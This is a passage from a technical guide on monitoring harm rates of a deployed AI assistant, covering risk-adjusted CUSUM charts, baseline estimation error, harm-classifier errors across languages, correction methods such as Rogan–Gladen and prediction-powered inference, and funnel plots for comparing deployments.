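An AI company can mostly avoid the problem by measuring run length in expected harm events instead of requests. When harm is rare, the chart's score depends only on how many harm events occur and how many the risk model predicts. In the invented example, the model predicts two harm events for 100,000 ordinary requests and two for 400 adversarial prompts, so both groups lower the running total by the same amount. If performance has not changed, both also produce two harm events on average, and the chart's behaviour depends only on how much expected harm has accumulated, not on which requests contributed it.

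*CGR-CUSUM* (Gomon, Nelissen and colleagues, 2022) describes a survival chart of this form, which uses only the observed failures and the accumulated expected failures. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of time to event* (Gandy, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2010) shows how to calculate the average number of events before such a chart raises an alarm. When conditions are stable, this number is roughly proportional to the ARL in calendar time.

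In the invented example, the chart with $R = 1.25$ and a limit of 8.3 gives a false alarm after an average of about 162,000 expected harm events. That takes five years with the harder mix, which has 620 expected events a week, and eight years with the baseline mix, which has 386. To get five years with both mixes, the company would only have to lower the limit to 7.8 for the baseline mix. It may prefer to keep the limit at 8.3, because the chart then detects real changes faster when more users are at risk.

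This works less well for surgery, where many patients face a high risk. In Wittenberg's two artificial mixes, the average risk of death works out at about 3.2% and 13.6%, so the ARLs correspond to roughly 400 and 590 expected deaths. The gap shrinks from 2.9-fold to 1.5-fold but does not disappear, because the death of a high-risk patient adds less to the total than the death of a low-risk one. In the chatbot example, this difference is negligible because even the riskiest stratum has a harm rate of only 0.5%.

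### Baseline rates that rest on few events

The risk model can also be wrong from the start because the baseline period contained too few harm events. Jones and Steiner (2012), in *Assessing the effect of estimation error on risk-adjusted CUSUM chart performance*, measured this effect by treating the 6,994 British heart operations as the whole population. They drew 1,000 random samples of 760 patients, each with about 50 deaths, and used each sample to set a control limit meant to give an ARL of 1,000 patients. The true ARLs ranged from 564 to 1,420. When the samples contained about 250 deaths, the standard deviation of the true ARL fell from 132 patients to 57.

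Most of the error came from uncertainty about the overall death rate. When the researchers gave every patient the same risk, so that there was nothing to adjust for, the standard deviation fell by only about 10%. A company with limited data should therefore get its overall rate right before refining the coefficients for individual languages or tasks. But the study assumed the mix stayed the same after the baseline period. If adversarial prompts become more common, an error in the estimated harm rate for those prompts will affect the overall rate too.

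The range from 564 to 1,420 probably understates the problem. In the simulations, sampling error affected only the control limit, and the researchers then calculated the true ARL using the true risk model. A real hospital would also use its estimated risks to score every patient. If those risks were too low, the running total would tend to rise with every operation.

Suppose the invented assistant's expected harm is, by chance, one standard error too low. The probability of an underestimate at least that large is about one in six.

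| Baseline data | Standard error of expected harm | Mean time to a false alarm, $R=1.25$ | Mean time to a false alarm, $R=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 5 years | 5 years |
| Ten weeks | 1.7% | 2 years | 1 year |
| One week | 5.5% | 15 weeks | 5 weeks |

A chart designed to detect small changes is also sensitive to small errors. The usual target of 400 baseline harm events gives a standard error of 5%, which is far too large for a chart with $R = 1.1$.

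Jones and Steiner suggest a remedy based on the *bootstrap*, which estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the data already collected. The analyst draws many samples of baseline patients with replacement and finds the limit each sample needs to reach the intended ARL. The analyst then chooses a final limit that achieves this ARL in 95% of the samples. With about 100 baseline deaths, this raised the limit from 2.71 to 2.84.

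*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) develops a more general method that also allows for errors in the scores. The method refits the risk model to each bootstrap sample, then tests how a chart using the refitted model would behave if the original data reflected the true distribution. In one simulation of survival times, the target was a false-alarm probability of at most 10%. Charts that ignored estimation error met this target in about 60% of cases, while the adjusted charts met it in about 90%, as intended.

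With ten weeks of baseline data, raising the assistant's limit from 8.3 to about 10.4 would give a 95% chance that the ARL is at least five years, but the chart would take about 17 days instead of 12 to detect the 13% rise in the running example. The delay seems worth accepting to avoid a chart that raises false alarms every few months. Zhang's dissertation, *Dynamic Probability Control Limits for Risk-Adjusted Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts* (2015), found that estimation error affected dynamic limits less than it affected fixed limits, but dynamic limits are not a substitute for raising the limit.

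More data does not help if the risk model's formula has the wrong shape. In ordinary logistic regression, each extra point on a risk score is assumed to multiply the odds of death by the same amount, which may not hold for the sickest patients. *Risk-adjusted CUSUM charts under model error* (Knoth, Wittenberg and Gan, 2019) uses power transformations to fit the data better, then calculates the effect of choosing the wrong transformation. The error hardly mattered for some mixes of patients but doubled the rate of false alarms for others. A model with the wrong shape can therefore work well for years, then fail when the mix moves towards patients whose risks it gets wrong.

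### A risk model that has aged

A risk model that was accurate when the company fitted it can become inaccurate later, because it adjusts for changes in the mix of requests but not for changes in how often the same kind of request leads to harm. If people who ask for personal advice are in worse distress than before, or attackers have improved their methods, an unchanged system causes more harm than the old rates predict.

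Suppose this has made expected harm 10% too low. The old risk model predicts 620 harm events a week, but the baseline system would now cause 689. The next table shows the results if the current system performs exactly like the baseline system, with each limit set for one false alarm every five years.

| $R$ | Control limit | Weekly change in score, correct model | Weekly change in score, aged model | Mean time to a false alarm, aged model |
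|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.6 | −3.2 | +3.7 | 11 days |
| 1.25 | 8.3 | −18.5 | −1.3 | 18 days |
| 2 | 10.6 | −211 | −142 | 24 weeks |

With $R=1.1$, each week adds $689 \times \ln 1.1 - 0.1 \times 620$, or about 3.7, so the total climbs steadily and passes 6.6 within two weeks. If the company investigates, finds nothing and resets the chart, the total will climb again. With $R=1.25$, the weekly change is still slightly negative, but it is now too small to bring the total back down after a chance rise. The chart with $R=2$ is the most tolerant, but it still gives a false alarm about twice a year.

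Errors of this size have occurred in intensive care. *Process monitoring in intensive care* reports that in 2003 the British version of APACHE II, a widely used risk model, gave participating intensive care units an average O/E ratio of 1.11, so its expected deaths were 10% too low. At the hospital in the study, the ratio was 0.78 over a similar period, so deaths there could have risen by 28% before the ratio reached 1. The study suggests several reasons why ratios differ, including how hospitals collect their data, so the model's age may not explain either ratio.

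Overestimating expected harm does more damage than underestimating it because nobody notices the error. If requests have become safer within strata and expected harm is 10% too high, the $R=1.25$ chart takes about 15 months, instead of 12 days, to detect a real 13% deterioration. Better safeguards have the same effect. If a new filter halves the success rate of adversarial prompts and total harm falls from 620 events a week to 495, harm from other prompts could rise by a third before the O/E ratio returned to 1.

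### Freezing, refitting and updating

A company can keep its original baseline, refit the risk model on a schedule, or update it continuously. Suppose the system slowly gets worse, with every stratum's harm rate rising by 1% a month. After two years, harm is 27% higher. A chart that compares the present with data $L$ months old on average, when harm grows by a fraction $g$ each month, sees a ratio of only

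$$\frac{O}{E} = (1+g)^L$$

| Baseline | O/E ratio after two years | Typical wait for an alarm, $R=1.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.27 | About six months |
| Refitted each quarter on the previous quarter's data | 1.03 | About a year |
| Updated each month on the previous month's data | 1.01 | About three years |

These figures ignore sampling error, which would cause some extra alarms. Even so, the chart with monthly updates has about a 50% chance of raising no alarm in two years. If it does raise one, an investigator will find a ratio of 1.01, because each update treats the latest deterioration as normal, and will probably dismiss the alarm.

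Jones and Steiner recommend updating an estimate that was based on limited data, but only with data from periods of normal performance. This excludes data from sudden failures that the chart has caught, but not from a slow deterioration, because each month looks normal compared with the one before.

The frozen baseline has the opposite weakness. If the system stays the same but requests within every stratum become 1% riskier each month, the harm counts match those in the example, and the frozen chart raises the same alarm. No statistical method can distinguish these two cases using only the counts and recorded risk factors. Singh and colleagues' methods can show engineers which groups have got worse, but either the requests or the system could have caused the higher harm rate within a group.

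Some medical monitoring charts update only the part of the risk that the hospital can't affect. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (Tran, Kvaløy and Kørner, 2025) splits cancer patients' risk of death into two parts. The general population's risk comes from national life tables, which can change from year to year, while the extra risk due to cancer is kept at its baseline level. The chart therefore adjusts if people in general live longer, but its baseline doesn't change if cancer treatment gets worse.

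An AI company can do something similar by replaying a sample of this month's requests through the baseline system and refitting the risk model to the resulting harm. Any increase in harm beyond chance must come from the requests. For the invented assistant, replaying 80,000 adversarial prompts would measure that stratum's harm rate with a relative standard error of 5%. Adversarial prompts account for about 40% of expected harm, so this adds an error of about 2% to the total. First messages are the safest to replay, because later messages in a conversation may reflect what the new model said earlier.

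### Keeping two charts

It is most practical to run a frozen chart beside an updated one. If both raise an alarm, harm has probably risen recently, and the company should check its latest changes first. If only the frozen chart raises an alarm, the cause is more likely to be a slow change, and a replay can show whether the requests or the system changed. If only the updated chart raises an alarm, the system may have got worse after an earlier improvement. For example, a good filter may have started to fail while harm is still below its original level.

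The company should lower the frozen chart's expected rates after confirming an improvement, so that the improvement does not hide an increase in other harm. It should raise them only when a replay shows that the requests themselves have become riskier.

Each time the company refits the updated model, it should also run the old and new versions on the same requests and publish the ratio of new to old expected harm. In the example of slow deterioration, each quarterly refit would raise expected harm by 3%. That looks small on its own, but eight such ratios multiply to 1.27, which is all the deterioration the updated chart had absorbed.

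AI companies will have to make these decisions often because they replace their systems so quickly. The ChatGPT data that Williams and colleagues analysed came from four successive models in about eight months. A frozen baseline can still be valid after a model is replaced, because the company wants to know whether the new model is worse than the old one. But the new model can bring new users and new uses, for which the old risk model has no good estimate.

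Releasing a new version every two months also limits how much data the company can collect on each one. At the baseline rate, the invented assistant would have about 3,300 harm events in that time, enough to refit the overall level to within about 2%. A product with a tenth of the traffic would have only 330, so its owner would do better to pool several releases with similar harm rates, or to use a larger $R$ and accept that the chart will miss small changes.

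## Harm classifiers that are less accurate in some languages

A company can't pay people to read ten million replies a week, so it uses an automated *harm classifier*, such as OpenAI's graders for ChatGPT, to label each reply as harmful or harmless. The observed number of harm events is therefore an estimate. If the classifier makes more mistakes in some languages, harm can appear to rise just because more people are writing in those languages.

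### Mistakes outnumber real harm

A classifier's *sensitivity*, $S$, is the share of harmful replies that it flags. Its *false-positive rate*, $f$, is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. If the true harm rate is $r$, the apparent rate is

$$a = S\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

When harm is rare, $1-r$ is almost 1, so false flags add nearly all of $f$ to the apparent rate. Suppose the true rate is 5 per 100,000 in every language and the classifier catches 80% of harmful replies, but raises four times as many false flags in a second language as in English.

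| Per 100,000 requests (invented numbers) | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful replies flagged | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 10 | 40 |
| Apparent harm rate | **14** | **44** |

The classifier correctly clears 99.99% of harmless English replies, but 71% of the English replies it flags are harmless, as are 91% of those it flags in the second language. If the second language grows from 5% to 15% of traffic, the apparent harm rate rises 19%, from 15.5 to 18.5 per 100,000 replies, even though the actual harm rate stays the same.

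### What adjusting for language hides

A risk model fitted to the classifier's labels would predict 14 harm events per 100,000 requests in English and 44 in the second language. It would therefore predict the rise to 18.5, and the O/E ratio would stay at 1.00. This would avoid a false alarm, but the risk model would contain the classifier's error and make the second language look about three times as dangerous as English. The company might respond by refusing more harmless requests from speakers of that language. If it reused the risk model in a product with a better classifier, it would also commit the constant risk fallacy.

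The same adjustment can hide real harm. Suppose the true rate in the second language was 20 per 100,000, but the classifier caught only 20% of harmful events. The apparent rate would again be 44 (4 real events and 40 false flags). The O/E ratio would again be 1.00, and the chart would look the same, even though speakers of that language experienced harm at four times the rate of English speakers.

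False positives also make a deterioration look smaller. If the true rate doubles from 5 to 10, the O/E ratio rises to 1.29 in English but only to 1.09 in the second language. If sensitivity in the second language were 20%, the ratio there would rise only to 1.02. A CUSUM chart with $R=1.25$ rises on average only when the O/E ratio is above 1.12, so a separate chart for the second language would tend to stay near zero even though users of that language faced twice the risk.

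### Tests across languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open moderation systems on cases that native speakers had written or checked in 11 languages. Three of the systems were recent *guard models*, which are language models trained to detect unsafe text. Some test cases expressed hate without slurs or swearing. Others were harmless but resembled hate speech, such as replies that quoted a hateful message to condemn it.

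| | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Implicit hate missed** | | | |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 15.0% | 49.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 8.6% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 0.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% |
| **Harmless cases flagged** | | | |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 43.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 69.0% | 56.7% |

All three systems missed the most hate in Hindi. They also had the fewest false positives there, so looking only at false positives would wrongly suggest that they treated Hindi speakers best.

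The larger systems did much better than the small one in nine of the languages, with an average C statistic of 0.81 compared with 0.65. In Arabic the statistic rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely better than guessing. PolyGuard missed fewer hateful Arabic cases than the others mainly because it flagged more cases, hateful or not. Native speakers could tell the Arabic and Hindi cases apart well, so the cases themselves don't explain the low scores.

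Some caution is warranted with these results because the guard models' purpose is to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech, and all three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, which sells a rival approach to moderation.

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, found no such drop in sensitivity in an independent study of Tuteliq's commercial system. The system caught 88.6% of harmful messages in English, 92.6% in Ukrainian and 97.9% in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, though the Surzhyk sample was small. It flagged 1.3% of harmless messages in English and 4.3% in Ukrainian, but the confidence intervals overlap. It caught 95.1% of harmful messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of reports from third parties. A software company commissioned the study, and language models wrote all the messages.

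*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 existing guard models with two of the researchers' own on six older multilingual benchmarks. Newer systems were usually better, but not always. Average F1 scores were 60 for the larger Llama Guard 3, 55 for the later Llama Guard 4, 77 for PolyGuard and 82 for the better of the researchers' two models. These averages pool all the languages, so they don't show whether the gaps between languages narrowed. Sabadin and colleagues' results suggest that these gaps can widen even as the average improves.

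### Dialects and language-model judges

Accuracy also varies within a language. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 prompts for image generators in five English dialects. One open filter flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation system caught a smaller share of harmful prompts in some dialects, with 25.4% in Jamaican English compared with 30.0% in standard English, and 24.1% in Bavarian compared with 31.9% in standard German. No native speakers checked the English dialect versions, so real dialect speakers might get different results. Training data balanced across the dialects removed the gap in a filter that the researchers trained themselves.

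Many companies use a general language model as the judge instead of a specialised classifier. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI safety institutes compared one such judge with human annotators in ten languages. The judge and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of replies in six languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The most common cause was replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the judge often accepted. Different institutes annotated different languages, so some of the variation between languages may come from how strict the annotators were.

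Other researchers report good agreement. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance with a maximum of 1, between 0.81 and 0.84 for Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. *IndicSafe* (2026) found a kappa of about 0.64 for GPT-4o on South Asian languages, using four labels instead of two. A judge can also fail to give any label. In an early experiment for *AfriGuard* (2026), up to 70% of judgments on unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked. A company that counted missing labels as harmless would make those languages look safer than they are.

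None of these tests can show whether a classifier is accurate enough to count rare harm. For online gambling, Tuteliq's system flagged none of the roughly 115 harmless English messages, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.2%, or 3,200 per 100,000. To be confident that the rate is below 10 per 100,000, a company would need to test about 30,000 harmless replies without a false flag. It also has to allow for chance when comparing languages. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the true error rate were 10% in each of ten languages, and each had 100 test cases, the highest and lowest measured error rates would still differ by about nine percentage points on average.

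### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the company knows how often its classifier errs, it can work backwards from the apparent rate to the true one. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978:

$$\hat r = \frac{a - f}{S - f}$$

The analyst subtracts the false positives, then scales up the remainder to allow for missed harm. In English this gives (14 − 10)/0.8, or 5 per 100,000. In the second language it gives (44 − 40)/0.8, which is also 5. (The $f$ in the denominator is too small to matter here.)

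The correction has to use separate error rates for each language. With the baseline mix, the overall false-positive rate is 11.5 per 100,000. If the company keeps using that figure after the second language has grown, it will calculate a corrected rate of (18.5 − 11.5)/0.8, or 8.75 per 100,000. That is a 75% increase, compared with 19% for the uncorrected rate, even though harm hasn't changed.

The correction is also unstable when harm is rare, because it subtracts the false-positive rate from an apparent rate that is nearly the same. If the company overestimates the false-positive rate in the second language by 10%, at 44 instead of 40, the estimated harm rate falls from 5 to zero. With a slightly larger error, it becomes negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the estimate to zero whenever the apparent rate is below the false-positive rate. This avoids a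 negative estimate, but the zero gives little information about the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes another instability, which occurs when the correction's denominator is close to zero. This would be a problem in a language where the classifier catches almost nothing.

For common outcomes, the method needs few human labels. In an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), about 200 labels are enough for a 95% interval less than ten percentage points wide. An interval of that width would be too wide to be useful for a harm rate of 0.005%.

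In the invented example, a standard error of 1 per 100,000 requires measuring the false-positive rate on about 1.6 million English requests and 6.3 million in the second language. People have to read only the flagged replies (about 220 in English and 2,750 in the other language), because an unflagged reply can't be a false positive. Measuring sensitivity to within about 5% also requires about 100 replies already known to be harmful in each language.

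### Checking flags in each language

Having people read a random sample of this week's flags in each language takes less work. If they confirm 4 out of every 14 flags in English, the rate of confirmed harm is 14 × 4/14, or 4 per 100,000. Dividing by the sensitivity of 80% gives a harm rate of 5 per 100,000. For the same standard error as before, people need to read only about 63 flags in English and 250 in the second language. This method also works if the false-positive rate changes from week to week.

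The company could read every flag. With 10 million requests and the harder language mix, there would be 1,850 flags a week, 400 of them for real harm. At one a minute, reading them would take about 31 hours. The baseline flags need to be reviewed the same way, because comparing confirmed harm with an expected count that includes false positives would make the system look far safer than it is.

Missed harm is much harder to measure. In the example, the classifier misses one harm event per 100,000 requests, so a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen unflagged replies to find one. Reading the replies that the classifier nearly flagged is more efficient if harmful replies tend to score higher than harmless ones. But in Arabic and romanised Hindi, the guard models could hardly distinguish hate from similar harmless text, so the missed replies could have any score below the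 threshold.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an AI judge monitoring customer transactions flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. There were no flags to check, and the Rogan–Gladen correction also gave an estimate of zero.

A company should test its harm classifier's sensitivity separately in each language, using harmful replies that native speakers have written or checked. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting that one language has a 20% error rate when the others have 10%. Detecting a 15% error rate takes about 800 per language. These tests will still miss kinds of harm that nobody thought to include.

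### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects both kinds of error without estimating either separately. The classifier labels all the replies, and people label a random sample of them. Let $a$ be the rate that the classifier reports for all replies, $a_{\text{sample}}$ its rate in the sample, and $y_{\text{sample}}$ the rate that people find there. The estimate is

$$\hat r = a + (y_{\text{sample}} - a_{\text{sample}})$$

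The classifier's harm rate in English is 14 per 100,000. If people find a rate of 5 per 100,000 in a very large sample where the classifier's rate is also 14, the correction is 5 − 14 = −9, and the corrected estimate is 14 − 9 = 5 per 100,000.

The sample has to come from current traffic. Lee and colleagues show that an old sample gives the wrong correction once the true harm rate has changed. The Rogan–Gladen method can reuse old labels, as long as the classifier's error rate on harmful replies and its error rate on harmless replies have both stayed the same.

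With rare harm, the basic formula is worse than ignoring the classifier. It needs 1.1 million human labels in English for a standard error of 1 per 100,000, whereas people working alone would need 500,000. This is because the classifier's many false flags add noise to the correction. A refined version, called PPI++, gives the classifier less weight:

$$\hat r = y_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(a - a_{\text{sample}})$$

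Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the basic formula, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The best value for English in this example is about 0.29, which reduces the number of labels needed to 386,000. Reading every flagged reply and randomly sampling only the unflagged ones reduces it further.

| Method (standard error of 1 per 100,000) | Human labels, English | Human labels, second language | Assumption about the classifier |
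|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, people only | 500,000 | 500,000 | None |
| PPI++ with a random sample | 386,000 | 464,000 | None |
| Every flag, plus a sample of unflagged replies | 101,000 | 101,000 | None |
| Rogan–Gladen | 320 | 2,850 | Both error rates are unchanged since they were measured |
| Sample of this week's flags | 160 | 350 | Sensitivity is unchanged since it was measured |

The methods that take the least work all depend on knowing the classifier's sensitivity. For weekly monitoring, a company will probably have to check a sample of flags and test sensitivity every few months, or sooner after a new model or a surge in requests in one language.

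### Monitoring with few human labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses this estimate to decide when to raise an alarm. At each step, the method calculates a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the baseline rate plus a chosen tolerance. The method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the company checks.

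In the question-answering test, each step had one human label and 15 unlabelled answers. The true average crossed the limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 using human labels alone. The errors in this test were common, but harm events can be much rarer. At a rate of 5 per 100,000, 500 randomly chosen replies would contain an average of 0.025 harm events.

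*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the statistics library glide, uses a simulation to show why repeated checks need this protection. The simulated company checks 100 conversations a week for made-up claims, and people label 20 of them. Calculating a new confidence interval each week produced four false alarms in 50 weeks, while the prediction-powered monitor produced none. In another simulation, the true rate began to rise after week 15, but the monitor gave no alarm until week 38, when the rate had almost doubled. It was slow partly because, unlike a CUSUM chart, it averaged the bad weeks with all the good ones before them.

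### Replacing the classifier

Harm rates measured before and after a change of classifier are not directly comparable, even if the new classifier is better. Suppose the new one catches 90% of harmful replies and has false-positive rates of 5 per 100,000 in English and 10 in the second language. With the harder language mix, the apparent rate drops from 18.5 to 10.25. If the company kept its old baseline, the change of classifier alone would make the system seem 45% safer.

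Changing the classifier can affect measured harm rates unevenly across languages. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the same 3,150 replies in ten languages. GPT-4o labelled 417 replies unsafe and Claude labelled 478, so changing from GPT-4o to Claude would have raised the measured harm rate by 15%. The paper describes the differences as minor because the shares labelled unsafe differed by only 1.93 percentage points. With the change to Claude, the number of replies labelled unsafe would have risen from 34 to 49 in Korean and fallen from 9 to 8 in English. GPT-4o also marked more replies as invalid, which may explain part of the overall increase.

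To make harm rates comparable before and after a classifier update, the company should score the same stored replies from the baseline period with both versions of the classifier. The old version's labels show whether the sample matches the published series, and the new version's labels provide the new baseline rates. The company then refits the risk model to the new labels and recalculates the chart from a date when it has scores from both versions.

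The bridge needs a separate calculation for each language. In the example, the new apparent rate is 68% of the old one in English but only 33% in the second language. With the baseline mix, the overall figure is 63%. If the company applied that single figure to the later mix, it would expect 11.6 harm events per 100,000 instead of 10.25, and an unchanged system would appear to have improved by 12%.

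Scoring the replies twice needs no human labels, but it needs a large sample. About 4.2 million English replies would contain 400 flags from the new version, enough for a standard error of 5%. People should then read some of the replies on which the two versions disagree, perhaps 200 in each language, to see whether the new version catches more harm or just makes fewer false flags. The company should keep the old classifier running until the new baseline is ready, so that a real deterioration can still trigger an alarm.

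## Comparing harm rates between deployments

A company that sells its assistant to hundreds of customers will want to know which deployments do the most harm. If it ranks them by O/E ratio, luck will largely determine which ones come top and bottom, even if the harm classifier and the risk model are perfect.

Suppose 100 small deployments each handle about 26,000 requests a month, enough for one expected harm event at the invented assistant's baseline rate, and all of them perform exactly at baseline. By chance, about 37 will have no harm events that month and about eight will have three or more, at least triple the expected number. A deployment with 200 expected harm events would rarely have a ratio of observed to expected events outside 0.8 to 1.2, so the small deployments fill both ends of the league table even though their underlying harm rates are the same.

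### How unreliable ranks are

*Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* (Marshall and Spiegelhalter, 1998) measured this uncertainty for 52 British clinics. The study drew a plausible true success rate for each clinic from the range that its data allowed, ranked the clinics, and repeated this 10,000 times. One clinic ranked 25th from the bottom after 1,315 treatments, but its true rank could have been anywhere from 15th to 36th. Another ranked sixth from the top with a success rate of 21.5%, but it had carried out only 82 treatments, too few to be confident that it belonged in the top half.

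Eighteen of the clinics had success rates significantly above or below the national average, but only one clearly belonged in the bottom quarter. Changes in rank were even less informative. One clinic fell 22 places in a year although its success rate did not change significantly.

With fewer events, a league table can be almost entirely noise. *Annual league tables of mortality in neonatal intensive care units* (Parry, Gould and colleagues, 1998) ranked nine units every year for six years, with about ten deaths per unit each year. After risk adjustment, lasting differences between units explained an estimated 0% of the variation in their annual results, with a 95% interval of 0% to 21%. One unit had significantly fewer deaths than expected over the whole period, but detecting this took six years of data.

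Annual rankings also make managers' actions look more effective than they are. A unit that comes last has usually performed badly and been unlucky, so it tends to improve the next year whatever anyone does. In the neonatal study, two units improved markedly after a bad year, even though nobody had told them their results.

### Funnel plots

A *funnel plot* shows the same ratios without ranking them. The statistician David Spiegelhalter described its use for comparing hospitals in 2005. Each deployment is a point, with its expected harm on the horizontal axis and its O/E ratio on the vertical axis. If a deployment performs at baseline, its number of harm events has a mean of $E$ and a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{E}$. Dividing by $E$ gives the ratio a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{E}$, so about 95% of such deployments should fall between

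$$1 \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{E}}$$

These limits narrow from left to right as expected harm increases, which gives the plot its shape. Analysts often add outer limits that only 0.2% of baseline deployments should cross. With 200 baseline deployments, about five would cross the upper 95% limit by chance, but any would cross the upper outer limit in only about one plot in five.

The formula assumes that harm counts follow a symmetrical bell curve, which is a bad approximation when $E$ is small. The *Poisson distribution*, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives exact probabilities. An analyst can use it to find the smallest number of harm events that a baseline deployment would reach no more than 2.5% of the time.

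| Expected harm events | Flagged by the formula at | Chance of a false flag | Flagged by the exact limit at | Chance of a false flag | Chance that the exact limit flags a true doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 events | 8.0% | 4 events | 1.9% | 14% |
| 10 | 17 events | 2.7% | 18 events | 1.4% | 70% |
| 100 | 120 events | 2.8% | 121 events | 2.3% | Almost 100% |

The exact limit rarely gives a false-alarm chance of exactly 2.5%, because harm events come in whole numbers. The last column matters more for safety. It shows that a small deployment can have twice the baseline harm rate and still have an 86% chance of staying inside the funnel. A record of no harm events is also weak evidence of safety, because zero events is below the lower limit only when at least 3.7 are expected.

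Some software draws the funnel with confidence intervals instead, which Seaton and Manktelow (2012) advise against in *The probability of being identified as an outlier*. Funnel limits should show the range of results expected if the true ratio is 1, whereas a confidence interval describes the uncertainty about a true rate given the observed data. Seaton and Manktelow found that with up to 50 expected deaths, limits based on the so-called exact confidence interval typically flagged only 1.2% of normal hospitals as too high, instead of the intended 2.5%. Such limits would also miss more of the truly dangerous hospitals.

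A funnel plot still needs risk adjustment. *Development of a data-driven case-mix adjustment model for comparison of hospital performance* (2022) compared deaths after hip fracture in Dutch hospitals. Nine hospitals had unusually high death rates before adjustment and eight did afterwards, but only three were in both groups.

Funnel plots are also a poor substitute for a CUSUM chart. Gomon, Sijmons and colleagues (2023), in *Inspecting the quality of care*, warn against redrawing them over overlapping periods, as Dutch hospitals do. Each new plot adds a chance of a false alarm, and a hospital that did well in earlier years can get worse for some time before its average leaves the funnel. A company should therefore use funnel plots to compare deployments over one period, and CUSUM charts to detect changes within each deployment.

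### Variation beyond chance

With enough data, the funnel's limits may become so narrow that most deployments fall outside them. This can happen because every risk model leaves something out, so true ratios will differ a little even between well-run deployments. Statisticians call this extra variation *overdispersion*. CRAN's *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios* gives an example using patients' lengths of stay in Arizona hospitals. Of the 54 groups of records, 25 fell outside the limits, and widening the limits to allow for overdispersion reduced that to nine.

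One way to widen them is to estimate the variance of the true ratios, $\tau^2$, and add it to the variance due to chance:

$$1 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{E} + \tau^2}$$

These limits never become narrower than $1 \pm 1.96\tau$, however much data a deployment has. If $\tau^2$ is 0.1, a deployment with 300 harm events against 200 expected has a ratio of 1.5, which is far above the ordinary limit of 1.14 but below the widened limit of about 1.64. This deployment is not unusual among the company's deployments, but its users still suffered 100 more harm events than they would have at baseline.

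Widened limits are therefore suitable for choosing which deployments to investigate first, but not for declaring the others safe. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'* (2026) argues that Dutch intensive care units inside the funnel may still differ systematically. The method of allowing for extra variation can also change which units are flagged as outliers. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) applied three such methods to 41 heart surgery hospitals and found three outliers in total, but all three methods identified only one of them.

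### Shrinking small deployments towards the average

An analyst can change the estimates instead of the limits. *Hierarchical shrinkage* pulls each deployment's ratio towards the average, most strongly for deployments with the least data, because a very high ratio is more likely to be due to chance in a tiny deployment than in a huge one.

The *gamma-Poisson model* is a simple version. It assumes that true ratios vary between deployments according to a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that covers only positive values, and that each deployment's harm events then follow a Poisson distribution. If the average true ratio is 1 and the prior has a weight of 10, the best estimate for a deployment is

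$$\text{shrunken ratio} = \frac{10 + O}{10 + E}$$

The estimate in effect adds ten harm events to both the observed and the expected count for every deployment. A deployment with 3 observed events and 1 expected then has a ratio of 13/11, or 1.18, instead of 3.0. One with 300 observed and 200 expected has a ratio of 310/210, or 1.48, instead of 1.5. The shrunken estimates therefore rank the large deployment last, because it had 100 more harm events than expected, whereas the league table would have ranked the small one last because of two extra events.

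The weight equals $1/\tau^2$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true ratios across deployments. A weight of 10 corresponds to the variance of 0.1 in the widened funnel and implies that about 95% of true ratios lie between 0.48 and 1.71. If the company's deployments differed more than that, the weight would be smaller and the estimates would shrink less.

*Incorporating natural variation into IVF clinic league tables* (Lingsma, Eijkemans and Steyerberg, 2009) applied similar reasoning to the ranks of 13 Dutch clinics. When chance was taken into account, the clinics' expected ranks ran from 1.4 to 11.9 instead of 1 to 13, and some clinics that an ordinary league table would have ranked apart were nearly tied.

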